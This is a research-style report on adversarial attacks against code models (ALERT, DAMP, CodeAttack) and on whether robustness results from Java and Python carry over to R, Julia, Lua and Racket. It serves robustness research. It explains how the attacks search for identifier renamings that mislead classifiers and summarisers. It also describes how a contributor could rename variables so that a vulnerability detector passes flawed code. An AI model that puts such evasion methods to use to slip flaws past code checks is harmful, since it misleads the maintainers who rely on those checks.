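# Adversarial robustness of code models across programming languages: do results from Java and Python hold for languages with little training data?

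## Code models, adversarial edits and the languages studied so far

A code model is a language model pre-trained on source code. Programmers use code models to explain, find and write code, and to check it for faults. They range from fairly small research models, such as CodeBERT and CodeT5, to the large general-purpose models behind coding assistants. A small change to the code a model reads, even renaming a variable, can cause it to make mistakes. Adversarial robustness is the ability to keep giving correct answers despite such changes. Researchers have measured it mostly in Java and Python. Other languages, including R, Julia, Lua and Racket, make up far less of the training data, and it is an open question how far the Java and Python results hold for them.

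### How code models learn, and what they do

*An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes the two stages in which code models usually learn. In pre-training, the model learns to predict parts of a large body of unlabelled code from the rest. CodeBERT fills in hidden tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one), while GPT-type models predict the next token from those before it. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller set of examples for one task, such as functions labelled "vulnerable" or "safe". The largest models can often perform a task from a written instruction, without fine-tuning.

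The choice of language matters in both pre-training and fine-tuning. Zhao, Das and Fard (2024), in *Studying Vulnerable Code Entities in R*, point out that the research models learned mainly from CodeSearchNet, a collection of Java, Python, PHP, JavaScript, Go and Ruby code. Such a model may have seen no R code before fine-tuning. In this sense, a low-resource language is one with little code in a model's training data, however many people use it.

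Four tasks come up most often in this report. In code summarisation, the model writes a sentence or so about what a function does. In code search, it ranks functions by how well they match a plain-English query. In code generation, it writes new code from a description or continues a partly written function. In defect detection, it classifies a function as faulty or sound; vulnerability detection is the same task for security flaws.

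### One renamed variable

*Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) includes the four-line C function below, which checks whether a buffer is empty. A classifier fine-tuned from CodeBERT labels it correctly.

```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

Their attack, ALERT, renames the parameter in both places where it occurs:

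```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *queue)
{
    return queue->offset == 0;
}
```

The function does exactly what it did before, and few programmers would pause over the change. The classifier now gives the wrong label.

ALERT found the name `queue` by searching. It hides the variable's name and has a pre-trained model, called the candidate generator, propose tokens to fill the gap. It keeps the proposals closest in meaning to the old name, tries them on the victim model (the model under test), and measures how confident that model remains in the correct label. It renames variables one at a time, starting with the most influential. If that fails, a genetic algorithm searches through combinations of names. An older attack, MHM, draws its names from a fixed list and fools the same classifier by renaming the buffer `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. Human judges rated the naturalness of MHM's examples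 2.18 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.95 for ALERT's.

A semantics-preserving edit leaves the program's behavior unchanged, however the edit was chosen. An adversarial edit is found by searching for a change that makes the victim model's output worse, while a random perturbation is chosen without such a search. Renaming `buffer` to `queue` was both semantics-preserving and adversarial, but the same edit would have been a random perturbation if a script had picked the new name at random.

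Du and colleagues require an adversarial code example to mislead the model, obey the language's syntax and do the same thing as the original program. Not all published attacks meet the last requirement. For example, CodeAttack, which Zhao and colleagues ran on R, can replace operators as well as names. The requirement can also be hard to meet, and the difficulty varies with the language. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of replacing `a + b` with `b + a`. This is harmless for numbers, but in Python `+` can also join strings, where order matters, and without declared types a tool has to infer whether the values are numbers or strings.

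### Searching, sampling and misleading

The meaning of a robustness score depends on whether the edits were random or chosen to make the model fail. Mahmud and colleagues rewrote whole Python projects at random, with no feedback from any model, and then set coding agents to fix real bugs in them. A coding agent is a model inside a program, the scaffold, that lets it read files, run commands and edit a project over many turns. They tested four models released in 2025 and 2026, in two scaffolds and on two benchmarks. Success rates fell by up to 6.7 percentage points, and the fall was statistically significant in 6 of the 16 combinations. They present these figures as lower bounds, because an adversary who picks the variants on which an agent does worst would do more damage than the average variant. So a small drop under random perturbation is weak evidence that a model would withstand an attack.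 In *NameTrap*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents, again only in Python, and found that deliberately chosen names did more harm overall than random or neutral ones.

Misleading names fall between random names and names found by search. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave models the same programs under four naming schemes: the original names, similar names, placeholders such as `var0`, and names borrowed from an unrelated function. The models are now older ones, and the table gives one model for each task.

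| Task and measure | Model | Original | Similar | Placeholder | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching code to a description (accuracy, %) | GPT-4o-mini | 88.26 | 84.65 | 79.73 | 67.89 |
| Code search (mean reciprocal rank, out of 100) | CodeBERT | 93.05 | 84.19 | 72.77 | 37.06 |
| Summarisation (ROUGE-L, overlap with a reference summary) | CodeT5 | 22.64 | 16.98 | 16.75 | 11.69 |
| Completion (% of solutions that pass the tests) | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.22 | 83.07 | 89.37 | 57.48 |

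Reciprocal rank is 1 when the right function comes first in the search results, one half when it comes second, and so on. Misleading names did the most harm in every row, even though they were taken from a randomly chosen function and not selected to do the most damage. Placeholders did much less harm, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 even did slightly better at completion with them. Shen and colleagues also ran a control in which the models had to infer a variable's type from code that already determined it. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by about three points at most, and no change from the original names was significant. The damage therefore depends on how much the task relies on names, so comparisons between languages need to use the same task.

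All these edits change the input to a trained model. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) treats poisoning attacks separately. In these attacks, an adversary adds doctored examples to the training data or tampers with the training itself.

### What the attacker can see

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and uses them to compute the attack. Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, introduced DAMP, an early white-box attack on networks that predate pre-trained models. Their best-known example is a Java method that sorts an array. The network code2vec, which predicts a method's name from its body, predicts `sort` with a probability of 98.54%. After DAMP renames the variable `array` to `ttypes`, the prediction changes to `contains`, with a probability of 99.97%.

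Training adjusts a model's weights θ to reduce a loss J(θ, x, y), which measures how far the model's answer on input x is from the correct label y. DAMP instead keeps θ fixed, replaces y with the label the attacker wants, and differentiates J with respect to the vector that encodes a variable's name in x. It uses the gradient to choose a new name from the model's vocabulary, renames the variable throughout the method, and repeats the process if the prediction has not changed. Trying random names could in principle find the same edit, but the number of equivalent programs grows exponentially.

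A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, typically a label and the model's confidence in it. Anyone who tests a commercial model through its public interface is in this position. ALERT and CodeAttack are both black-box attacks. The drawback of such attacks is the number of queries they need. Du and colleagues compared five black-box attacks on three models and found that those with the highest success rates tended to be the slowest.

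Attack success rate is the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds, counting only those the model handled correctly beforehand. It depends on the attack as much as on the model. Yang and colleagues measured rates of 53.62% for ALERT and 35.66% for MHM against the same CodeBERT vulnerability classifier, with the same pool of candidate names. A Java figure from one attack and an R figure from another would differ by roughly this much even if models were equally fragile in both languages.

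### Three claims that share the word "transfer"

Some researchers use "transfer" to mean that one attack method works in several languages. *CodeAttack* (2022) uses "transferability" this way, for an attack that succeeds on several tasks and in different programming languages. The procedure stays the same in a new language, but it is run on new functions and finds new edits.

Attack transfer means that edits found on one model also work on another; the programming language does not have to change. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026) relies on this. The attacker prepares an adversarial snippet on a small model with open parameters, then uses it against a large or closed one. Yefet and colleagues mention a variant in which the attacker first trains a model to imitate the closed one, using the closed model's answers.

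Robustness transfer means that training which makes a model robust in one programming language also makes it robust in another. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this happens. Models fine-tuned on perturbed Python data showed a notable drop in performance in preliminary tests on Java and C++. The paper lists static typing, prompts without a fixed skeleton, and fewer training examples in those languages as possible reasons. Java and C++ may differ from the Python set-up in all three ways, so the tests cannot show which one matters.

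Whether results from Java and Python hold for low-resource languages depends on whether attack methods work across languages and whether robustness in one language carries over to another. Attack transfer is when an adversarial example made for one model also fools another model, so a high transfer rate between two models tested on Java code is not evidence about R.

The claim about methods also has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that the method does some damage in the new language too. The strong version is that it does about as much damage there and identifies the same models as fragile. Readers can rely on a Java score for another language only if the strong version holds. Even within one language, the ranking of models can change with the scaffold, which is a reason for caution about the strong version. On one benchmark of Python bug reports, Mahmud and colleagues found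 that Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in one scaffold, the smallest loss of the four models, and 5.2 points in the other, the largest.

### Which languages researchers have tested

*Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) systematically reviews 45 papers from 2019 to 10 September 2024 and gives the fullest count of papers by language. In metamorphic testing, the tester changes an input in a way that should leave the output unchanged and checks whether it does, which avoids working out the right answer by hand. Many of the 45 papers test several languages, so the counts add up to more than 45.

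| Language | Papers | Share of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Java | 33 | 73% |
| Python | 19 | 42% |
| C | 14 | 31% |
| C++ | 10 | 22% |
| JavaScript | 5 | 11% |
| C# | 4 | 9% |
| Go | 4 | 9% |
| Ruby | 4 | 9% |
| PHP | 3 | 7% |
| TypeScript | 1 | 2% |

R, Julia, Lua, Racket and Rust do not appear in the review. The evidence looks even narrower when sorted by paper, since 14 of the 45 papers test only Java. The entries for Go and Ruby come from the same four papers, and those for PHP come from three of these, so the review's evidence on all three languages depends on four sets of experimental choices. Coverage of models is also uneven, with CodeBERT appearing in 15 papers and GPT-type models in 5.

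A language missing from the table may still have been studied. Zhao and colleagues published their R study in February 2024, within the review's period, but it is not in the table. This may be because Asgari and colleagues excluded attacks that change what the program does.

They attribute the dominance of Java and Python to wide use, mature tools and ready-made datasets, and note that it matches practice poorly, since programmers also rely heavily on assistants such as GitHub Copilot for JavaScript and C#. They also recommend always reporting robustness results separately for each language, because an average can hide a weakness. Suppose a test set holds 900 Java functions and 100 R functions, and an attack succeeds on 30% of the Java and 70% of the R. The pooled success rate is 34%, so a reader who sees only that number will think the model is about as robust in R as in Java.

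Papers published since the review closed continue the pattern. *HEJ-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for automated program repair, applies eight semantics-preserving edits to Java code. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (2026) also uses only Java; it presents its testing method as general but cautions that the robustness scores may not carry over to other languages. Few studies compare languages directly. *A Tertiary Review of Large Language Model-Based Code Generating Tasks* (2026), a review of reviews, cites a review that compared robustness across languages and found that results from Python often transfer only partially to C. Since C has plenty of public code, this finding gives little reason to expect Python results to hold for Julia, but it is limited evidence because the summary is two steps removed from the experiments.

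### Who depends on the answer

R is widely used, even though it makes up little of the training data for code models. Zhao and colleagues count over 20,000 packages in CRAN, its main public archive, and cite a 2023 IEEE Spectrum ranking that put R eleventh among programming languages. Most of its users work in statistics and data analysis. Julia has a similar group of users in numerical and scientific computing.

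An analyst might inherit an R script from a colleague and have a model summarise it before reusing it. The script contains a data frame called `controls` that, after several revisions, holds the treated patients. If the model relies on the name instead of the code, the summary will be wrong, and the analyst may well not notice. The analyst's employer may have picked the model because it was robust to renaming in Java, which would be a poor reason if that result does not hold for R. A maintainer who uses a vulnerability detector to screen contributions to a Julia package faces a more direct risk, because a contributor can keep a flaw and rename the variables around it until the detector passes the code. Robustness training on Python examples may not protect a team's R code.

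If models are instead more robust to adversarial edits in R than in Java, a team that relies on the Java figures will reject a usable tool or spend money on defences it does not need.

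## Choosing the languages and the models to compare

Before running any attacks, a team that wants to know whether its Java results hold for R has to choose which languages to compare with Java, what code to test on and which models to test. Each choice can create a difference between two languages' results that has nothing to do with robustness.

### Measuring how much data a language has

Researchers judge whether a language is low-resource by its number of public repositories, its share of a model's pre-training code, or the number of labelled examples available for fine-tuning. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2026) gives GitHub repository counts from 2 July 2025. *Do Current Language Models Support Code Intelligence for R Programming Language?* (Zhao and Fard, 2024) gives the number of training examples, each a function paired with its description,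 in CodeSearchNet and in a matching set that Zhao and Fard built for R. A dash in the table means that neither paper gives a count.

| Language | GitHub repositories | Labelled training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 251,820 |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 164,923 |
| PHP | – | 241,241 |
| Go | – | 167,288 |
| JavaScript | – | 58,025 |
| R | 981,000 | 32,671 |
| Ruby | – | 24,927 |
| Lua | 517,000 | – |
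| Haskell | 155,000 | – |
| Julia | 81,000 | – |
| Racket | 22,200 | – |

R looks scarce when measured by repositories, with about a nineteenth of Java's total, but it has more labelled examples than Ruby, one of the six languages in CodeSearchNet. Ruby also shows how loosely the term "low-resource" is used. It has about a tenth as many examples as PHP, and Joel, Wu and Fard (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation* that one source puts it in a "medium" band while others call it low-resource. They treat both Ruby and Rust, which has 3.5 million developers, as low-resource.

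Repository counts also depend on the filter. R has nearly twice as many repositories as Lua overall, but among those starred (bookmarked) by at least ten or so users, Lua is slightly ahead, with 19,000 to R's 18,000. The date of the count matters too. Gleam, which had its first stable release in March 2024, had 2,900 repositories in July 2025, but only 560 of them existed before March 2024. Training data that stops in early 2024 can therefore contain very little Gleam.

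A language's share of the pre-training data bears most directly on what a model has learned, but it is the hardest figure to get because the makers of commercial models seldom publish it. Other collections have to serve as proxies. *Selective Left-Shift* (Samaraweera, Supun and Perera, 2026) cites CodeNet, a large collection of solutions to programming problems, which has 3.2 million samples in Python and 10,800 in Julia. That ratio of about 300 to 1 is close to the ratio of the two languages' GitHub repositories, which is 265 to 1. The proxies differ more for R. Python has 22 times as many repositories as R, but less than 8 times as many labelled examples.

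None of these counts predicts well how a model will do. Giagnorio and colleagues gave four large models three sets of programming tasks and measured pass@1, the share of tasks for which a model's single attempt passes all the tests. Scores were higher in Lua than in R for 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task set, and higher in Julia than in R for 10, although Julia has a twelfth of R's repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that models do better in Lua because it resembles Python. If they are right, a tester who picks languages by repository count alone will confuse the effect of scarce data with the effect of distance from a well-covered language. Adding a second low-resource language that resembles Python more than R does would at least make the problem visible.

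### Why the label belongs to a model and a language together

A language may be missing from a model's pre-training data, present in small amounts, or missing from pre-training but added in fine-tuning. Which of these applies to R depends on the model.

CodeT5 was pretrained mainly on CodeSearchNet, so the 32,671 R functions that Zhao and Fard used to fine-tune it were the first R code it was trained on, or close to it. StarCoder, an open model from the BigCode project, was pretrained on permissively licensed GitHub code in more than 80 languages, including R. If renaming variables in R functions misleads both models, one possible explanation for CodeT5 is that it was trained on R only in fine-tuning, but this can't explain StarCoder's errors. A claim that models are fragile in R therefore needs the model's name and whatever its makers have disclosed about the R code in its training data.

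Models behave differently in languages that are almost absent from their pre-training data than in languages that are only scarce there. Giagnorio and colleagues included Gleam and another new language, MoonBit, for this reason. Pass@1 averaged 9% in these two, compared with 62% in their five low-resource languages (R, Lua, Haskell, Julia and Racket) and 79% in Python and Java. Syntax errors made up about two thirds of GPT-4o's failures in Gleam and MoonBit, and 90% of o3-mini's failures in Gleam. In most of the other languages they made up less than 10% of failures, although the figure for Java was about 30%.

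Attack success rate counts only the inputs that a model gets right before the attack, so a language is worth attacking only if the model solves enough tasks in it. On the hardest of the three task sets, which has 227 tasks, GPT-4o solved about 1% in Gleam, or two tasks, which is too few for a meaningful success rate. In Racket it solved 32%, or about 73 tasks, which is enough to measure a large effect but not a small one. A pilot run on unedited code, before building an attack, will show whether a model solves enough tasks in a given language.

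Fine-tuning can quickly improve a model's performance in a language with little training data. Samaraweera and colleagues worked with Ballerina, a language for cloud services that barely appears in pre-training data. They had the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B write Ballerina programs, gave it compiler errors and failed tests until the programs passed, and then trained it on the programs that passed. After a further round of reinforcement learning, pass@1 had risen from about 4% to 49.7%, without any human-written Ballerina examples. The same method raised the model's Julia score by 24.6 points. Samaraweera and colleagues measured only correctness on unedited tasks. A model that learned nearly all its Ballerina from programs in its own style might be unusually sensitive to unfamiliar names, and their set-up would be well suited to testing this.

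### Translated problems and native code

The tester can give models the same problems in every language or use code that programmers originally wrote in each one.

Shared problems usually come from HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks from OpenAI, each with a description, a function signature and tests. HumanEval-X has hand-made versions in Python, Java, C++, JavaScript and Go, none of which is a low-resource language. MultiPL-E includes low-resource languages because it translates HumanEval and MBPP, a larger set of basic Python exercises, into 24 languages, including R, Julia, Lua and Racket.

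Translation keeps the problem and its tests the same, so a lower score in Racket than in Java cannot come from harder problems. But only portable problems can be used. When Giagnorio and colleagues extended MultiPL-E to Gleam and MoonBit, they dropped 6 of 161 HumanEval tasks and 27 of 399 MBPP tasks as too specific to Python. Keeping only tasks available in all nine of their languages left 154 HumanEval tasks and 355 MBPP tasks. Many of these are so simple that knowledge of the language hardly matters. One MBPP task is to compute the volume of a cube, and the function body that solves it in MoonBit, `return l * l * l;`, would also work in Java.

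Even the descriptions need careful translation, because type names differ between languages. Python's `List` corresponds to MoonBit's `Array`, and a Python array corresponds to MoonBit's `FixedArray`. A careless translation would mislead the model even without an attack, and the resulting error would look like the model's weakness in that language.

Translated tasks also suit code generation much better than other uses. The translators convert the description, signature and tests and leave the function body for the model to write, whereas an attack on a summariser or a vulnerability detector needs an existing body to edit. HumanEval is also public and was originally written in Python, so a model may have memorised some of the Python solutions. An edit that disturbs a memorised answer could make the model look more fragile in Python than in Racket, where it had less to memorise.

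Native code keeps the libraries, habits and naming customs of its own community, which matter when an attack renames identifiers. However, the tasks are not guaranteed to be equally hard across languages. Zhao and Fard, for example, built their R set from open-source packages that had changed within the past year. They left out personal projects and kept only functions with documentation in a standard format, which gave 40,833 functions from 1,583 repositories. Three quarters come from packages that use the tidyverse, a family of data-handling packages with its own style. Zhao and Fard found that the difference between this style and base R markedly affected performance, especially in summarisation. The set does not include the one-off analysis scripts that many R users write, so results from it describe documented package code, mostly in the tidyverse style.

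Some collections have native tasks in many languages. McEval covers 40, but it has only about 50 tasks per language, fewer than 10 of them hard, and the tasks differ between languages. Giagnorio and colleagues combined native tasks with translation. They pooled McEval's 385 hard tasks from all 40 languages, then removed 35 without tests, 87 duplicates, and those too closely tied to their original language (36, by subtraction). They translated the remaining 227 into each of their nine languages. The result, McEval-Hard, has the same tasks in every language, and the tasks don't all come from Python. GPT-4o's pass@1 scores, in per cent, show how much the choice of tasks matters.

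| Task set | Python | Java | Lua | Julia | R | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 91.23 | 83.96 | 81.69 | 72.40 | 64.35 | 60.00 |
| MBPP | 84.90 | 76.11 | 70.85 | 74.00 | 64.85 | 63.66 |
| McEval-Hard | 77.67 | 59.30 | 65.42 | 52.42 | 55.02 | 32.25 |

Java leads R by 20 points on HumanEval, 11 on MBPP and 4 on McEval-Hard, where Lua scores higher than Java. The gap between languages varies this much by benchmark even on unedited tasks, so it is a poor baseline for measuring the gap after an attack.

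Even the ranking of languages can reverse between collections of native data. In *SoK*, a review of security in AI tools for code, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested six large models on vulnerability detection, using two collections of real functions. The models did better in C than in C++ on BigVul. With the same prompt on MegaVul, they did best in Java, then C++, then C. Wu and colleagues attribute the reversal to differences between the collections. They also suggest that the MegaVul ranking reflects how common each language is on GitHub, but the BigVul result weakens that explanation, because the languages were equally common on GitHub in both experiments.

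Translated tasks, preferably from more than one source, are the better starting point for code generation. Summarisation, search and vulnerability detection need code originally written in each language. For these tasks, the tester can at least match functions across languages by length and type of project, and check whether the languages rank in the same order in a second collection.

### Whether larger models resist the same edits

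Most published attacks target small encoders, which turn code into a numerical representation that an added layer uses to make a prediction. In *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension* (2022), Li, Wu and Zhao called CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT the two most widely used pre-trained models for code, and tested their defence on both. CodeBERT has about 125 million parameters. The models that programmers use now are hundreds of times larger, and could be more robust or less. More training might teach a model to follow what a program does, or it might strengthen the model's associations between names and meanings.

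In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) tested nine models on Python, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, both released in late 2025. The models had to predict what a program would return for a given input. Most could try again after a wrong answer was flagged, for up to five rounds. The programs were 479 contest solutions from the LiveCodeBench benchmark and 800 short functions from another benchmark, CruxEval. They applied five types of semantics-preserving edits at random places in the programs. One replaced names with random strings such as `eAJMfVcq`. Another, partial loop unrolling, removed the last one or two passes from a loop and wrote them out after the loop. The table gives the percentage of LiveCodeBench programs for which each of five models predicted the correct result. The last column is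 calculated from the others.

| Model | Original | Random names | Unrolled loop | Share of score kept after unrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 38.6 | 46.8 | 9.4 | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder (7B) | 62.6 | 76.6 | 18.4 | 29% |
| Qwen3-Coder (30B) | 50.5 | 54.7 | 15.4 | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 29.0 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 29.6 | 30% |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska report performance drops of up to 70% and conclude that even the strongest models are fragile. The 70% drop comes from loop unrolling and probably overstates the damage. All nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original score under this edit, regardless of how high that score was. Programs without loops can't be edited this way. If the scores count those programs as failures, a perfect model would also score about 30%, and most of the drop would come from the counting.

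Nearly every program has a name to replace, so this problem should affect the renaming column less. Scores in that column may instead be too high. Each program had up to two renamed versions, and if a correct answer on either one earned credit, the models had extra chances. That would explain why random names seem to help all seven of the smaller open models. Gemini 3 nevertheless lost 32 points on LiveCodeBench and 11 on CruxEval, while GPT-5.2 gained about a point on each. So a near-perfect score on the original programs did not guarantee resistance to renaming. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) supports this conclusion. It also perturbed CruxEval programs and their inputs, and scores were generally a bit lower, but GPT-5.2's were substantially lower.

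Wu and colleagues compared six large models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with UniXcoder, a small encoder of CodeBERT's generation. They fine-tuned UniXcoder to detect vulnerabilities in BigVul functions and gave the large models the same task as a written instruction. On a base set of 100 vulnerable and 100 sound functions in C and C++, UniXcoder had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed flaws and false alarms) of about 0.85, against 0.61 to 0.66 for the large models. Wu and colleagues then applied six kinds of edit from earlier work. Renaming and fake sanitisation, which makes unsafe code look as if it checks its input, worked against every model. Accuracy changed by about 4.4% of its original value for GPT-4o and 6.1% for UniXcoder, compared with 18.7% for Llama 4 and 19.1% for Gemini.

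On this task the small encoder, UniXcoder, was more robust than most of the large models. Its size may not be the reason, since it was trained on the same collection and the large models were not. GPT-4o's first place is also doubtful, because its accuracy in C++ rose under attack. Wu and colleagues attribute this rise largely to a low starting score on the functions used for one of the edits.

In code translation the large models did better. Wu and colleagues compared the six large models with published results for encoders and other small models, including CodeT5. They used 200 examples from each of two benchmarks, one for Java and Python and one for Java and C#. On the Java and Python benchmark, whose edits preserve meaning, the large models lost less. The Java and C# benchmark scores translations by their overlap with a reference translation. When its edits rebuilt the code from its syntax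 tree or deleted part of that tree, the large models lost 26% to 72% of their score, depending on model and edit, while the small ones lost 56% to 85%. Changes to function signatures, however, hurt the large models more. Deleting part of a program changes what it does, so the deletion results don't measure robustness to semantics-preserving edits.

In the Java and Python benchmark, Qwen3 solved 88.0% of tasks when translating from Java to Python but 55.8% in the other direction, where edits lowered its score by a further 38%. This happened because its Java often did not fit the form that the test program required. Including examples in the prompt reduced the problem. The result would have looked like a lack of robustness in Java to anyone comparing the languages without reading the failures.

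Large models are not stable in Java either. In *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?*, Le-Cong, Le and Murray (2025) asked eight of them to write formal specifications, which a verification tool then checked. A formal specification states precisely what a program requires and guarantees. They used 700 Java programs and 6,219 variants made with 18 semantics-preserving edits. When a model succeeded on the original program, it failed on an edited version 27.2% to 39.2% of the time. Some of these failures may be unrelated to the edits. Without worked examples, the best models succeeded on only about 10% of the original programs, and Le-Cong and colleagues sampled answers with enough randomness that a model could succeed on a program once and fail on it the next time.

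The evidence so far does not show that larger models are generally more robust. They did better in translation but worse in vulnerability detection. The figures for larger models also come mostly from ready-made or random edits, so a difference between them and ALERT's success rate on CodeBERT does not show an effect of model size.

### Single-language and multilingual models

A model trained on one language might learn it more deeply, while a multilingual model might learn patterns that do not depend on any one language's surface form. In *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2025) compared single-language and multilingual versions of Salesforce's CodeGen, each with 2 billion parameters. They applied 34 kinds of perturbation to HumanEval and MBPP, producing 38,692 altered tasks. Some perturbations changed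 function or variable names or the structure of partial code, and others changed the written description. The single-language version was more resilient "in certain contexts".

This finding is modest and applies only to Python. The single-language version of CodeGen is the multilingual version with further training on Python, so its advantage may come from that extra training even if the other languages did no harm. Liu and colleagues also rank models first by their score under perturbation, which favours models that already scored higher without it.

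A low-resource language seldom has enough code to pre-train a model on that language alone, so a tester is more likely to choose between fine-tuning on that language only and fine-tuning on it together with other languages. Zhao and Fard tried both for R with CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5. Adding the six CodeSearchNet languages helped some models on R and not others. They did not attack the resulting models, so the effect of mixed training on robustness in R is unknown.

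### The missing tests, and which models to include

No one appears to have published a robustness test of a 2026 frontier model in R, Julia, Lua or Racket. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 are about a year old, and the studies above tested them only in Python. Mahmud and colleagues used models from 2025 and 2026, also only in Python. Giagnorio and colleagues covered the low-resource languages, but with older models and unedited tasks. A study of six code-generation models, described in a later section, compares Java, C++ and JavaScript. Any claim about a current model's robustness in R is therefore an extrapolation from another language and, in most cases, from an older model.

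A new comparison can narrow this gap by including models chosen for different reasons. Testing CodeBERT or a similar encoder makes the results easier to compare with most of the published attacks. With an open model whose training set is documented, such as StarCoder, the tester can look up how much R it was trained on. Users will care most about the results for a current commercial model, though the tester can only guess how much R was in its training data.

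A comparison should test every model in every language. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues on C and C++, the average loss of accuracy across four edits in C ranged from 2.5% for UniXcoder to 29.1% for Gemini. The results for any one model differed by at most 13 points between C and C++, and by less than 7 for every model except GPT-4o. If a tester had used UniXcoder for C and Gemini for C++, the difference between the models would have looked like a difference between the languages.

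## Rebuilding an attack for a new language

Because attacks differ in strength, a team comparing languages should adapt a single attack to all of them. For R, CodeAttack is the obvious starting point. *CodeAttack* presents the method as independent of the programming language, and Zhao and colleagues have already run it on R functions. But several of its parts need rebuilding or checking for R, and in any language it often produces code that no longer works.

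### How CodeAttack finds an edit

CodeAttack targets models that take code as input and produce text or code, such as summarisers and translators. It first finds the tokens that most affect the output, then replaces them one at a time.

To measure a token's influence, CodeAttack hides the token behind a mask, sends the function to the victim model, and compares the model's logits with those for the original function. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a possible output token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The influence of token xᵢ is

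I(xᵢ) = Σₜ oₜ − Σₜ o′ₜ

where oₜ is the logit of the correct output token at position t when the model reads the original code, and o′ₜ is the corresponding logit when xᵢ is hidden. Suppose a model summarises a function in three words whose logits are 9, 7 and 8, a total of 24. If hiding the name `cutoff` lowers them to 8, 3 and 7, the total falls to 18 and the influence of `cutoff` is 6. Hiding a bracket might lower the total by only 0.5. The two sums can also cover outputs of different lengths, so a token's influence partly reflects how hiding it changes the length of the output.

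CodeAttack takes the tokens in order of influence. It hides the first one again, and this time CodeBERT, the candidate generator, fills the gap. CodeBERT splits uncommon words into fragments, so CodeAttack masks all the fragments of a token and combines the predictions. It keeps the top 50 and applies two filters:

- The replacement may contain at most one operator more or one fewer than the original. Brackets and punctuation count as operators.
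- The replacement must contain the same number of code tokens as the original, and they must be of the same class: keywords, identifiers or "arguments", which here means literal values such as numbers and strings.

CodeAttack then tries the remaining replacements in the code. The attack succeeds once the quality of the victim model's output falls by a set amount. CodeAttack measures quality as overlap with a reference answer, using BLEU for summaries and a variant, CodeBLEU, for code. If no replacement lowers the quality enough, CodeAttack keeps one and moves on to the next token. It may change at most 40% of the tokens, and the cosine similarity between the original and the edited code must be at least 0.5. Cosine similarity compares two vectors that represent the texts, and identical texts score 1.

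Both limits are loose. The Java functions in the translation data average 38.51 tokens, so the first limit allows about 15 changes, but the attack on CodeT5 needed only about two. The second limit, a minimum similarity of 0.5, would probably reject few edits, since *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found average similarities between 93% and 98% for five other attacks on a similar measure.

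CodeAttack's search stops at a BLEU threshold, but Zhao and colleagues found little documentation for it in the published code. They tried three thresholds for R without knowing which ones had produced the published PHP, Python and Java results. A search that stops earlier in one language does less damage there, so a tester should use the same threshold for every language and report it. CodeAttack also needs logits, which many commercial services don't return. For summarisation, Duan and colleagues avoid the need for logits by scoring only the text that the model writes.

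### Which parts depend on the language

Masking, ranking and trying replacements would work on any text, but the filters have to recognise operators, keywords and names. *CodeAttack* shows the filters' effect by attacking the same C# method with and without them. Without filters, the attack replaced the keyword `public` with two opening brackets. With both filters, it replaced `public` with `static`, another C# keyword, but it also turned the loop header `for (int j = 0; j < mbr.NumColumns; j++)` into `for (int j > 0; jj < mbr.NumColumns; j++)`. The new header passes the filters but isn't valid C#, and the loop variable now has two names.

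CodeAttack splits code into tokens with a tokenizer from the CodeNet project. Its list of operators includes the full stop and the percent sign, which suits Java but not R. According to *The R Language Definition*, R's official manual, names may contain full stops, and programmers may define their own operators between percent signs. A tokenizer that follows the Java rules would split the R name `cut.off` into two identifiers and an operator. The filters would then reject the harmless replacement `cutoff`, because it contains one identifier instead of two, but accept `cut-off`, which means `cut` minus `off` in R. They could also let the attack drop a percent sign from `%in%`, R's test for membership, which would stop the code from parsing.

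Zhao and colleagues describe using an R grammar for the parsing tool tree-sitter to sort the attacked tokens into types for analysis, but they do not describe an R version of the filters. Anyone who repeats their experiment should check how the filters split a few dozen R functions before running the attack.

Reserved words and naming rules also differ. R reserves `next`, `repeat` and `function`, which are legal names in Java (`next` is a common method name), while Java reserves `class` and `new`, which are legal names in R. A filter that used the Java list would therefore let some illegal R names through and block some legal ones. Python programmers often start a name with an underscore, which R does not allow. Even a legal name can break convention. `maxValue` looks normal in Java but would stand out in R code whose other names are written like `max_value`.

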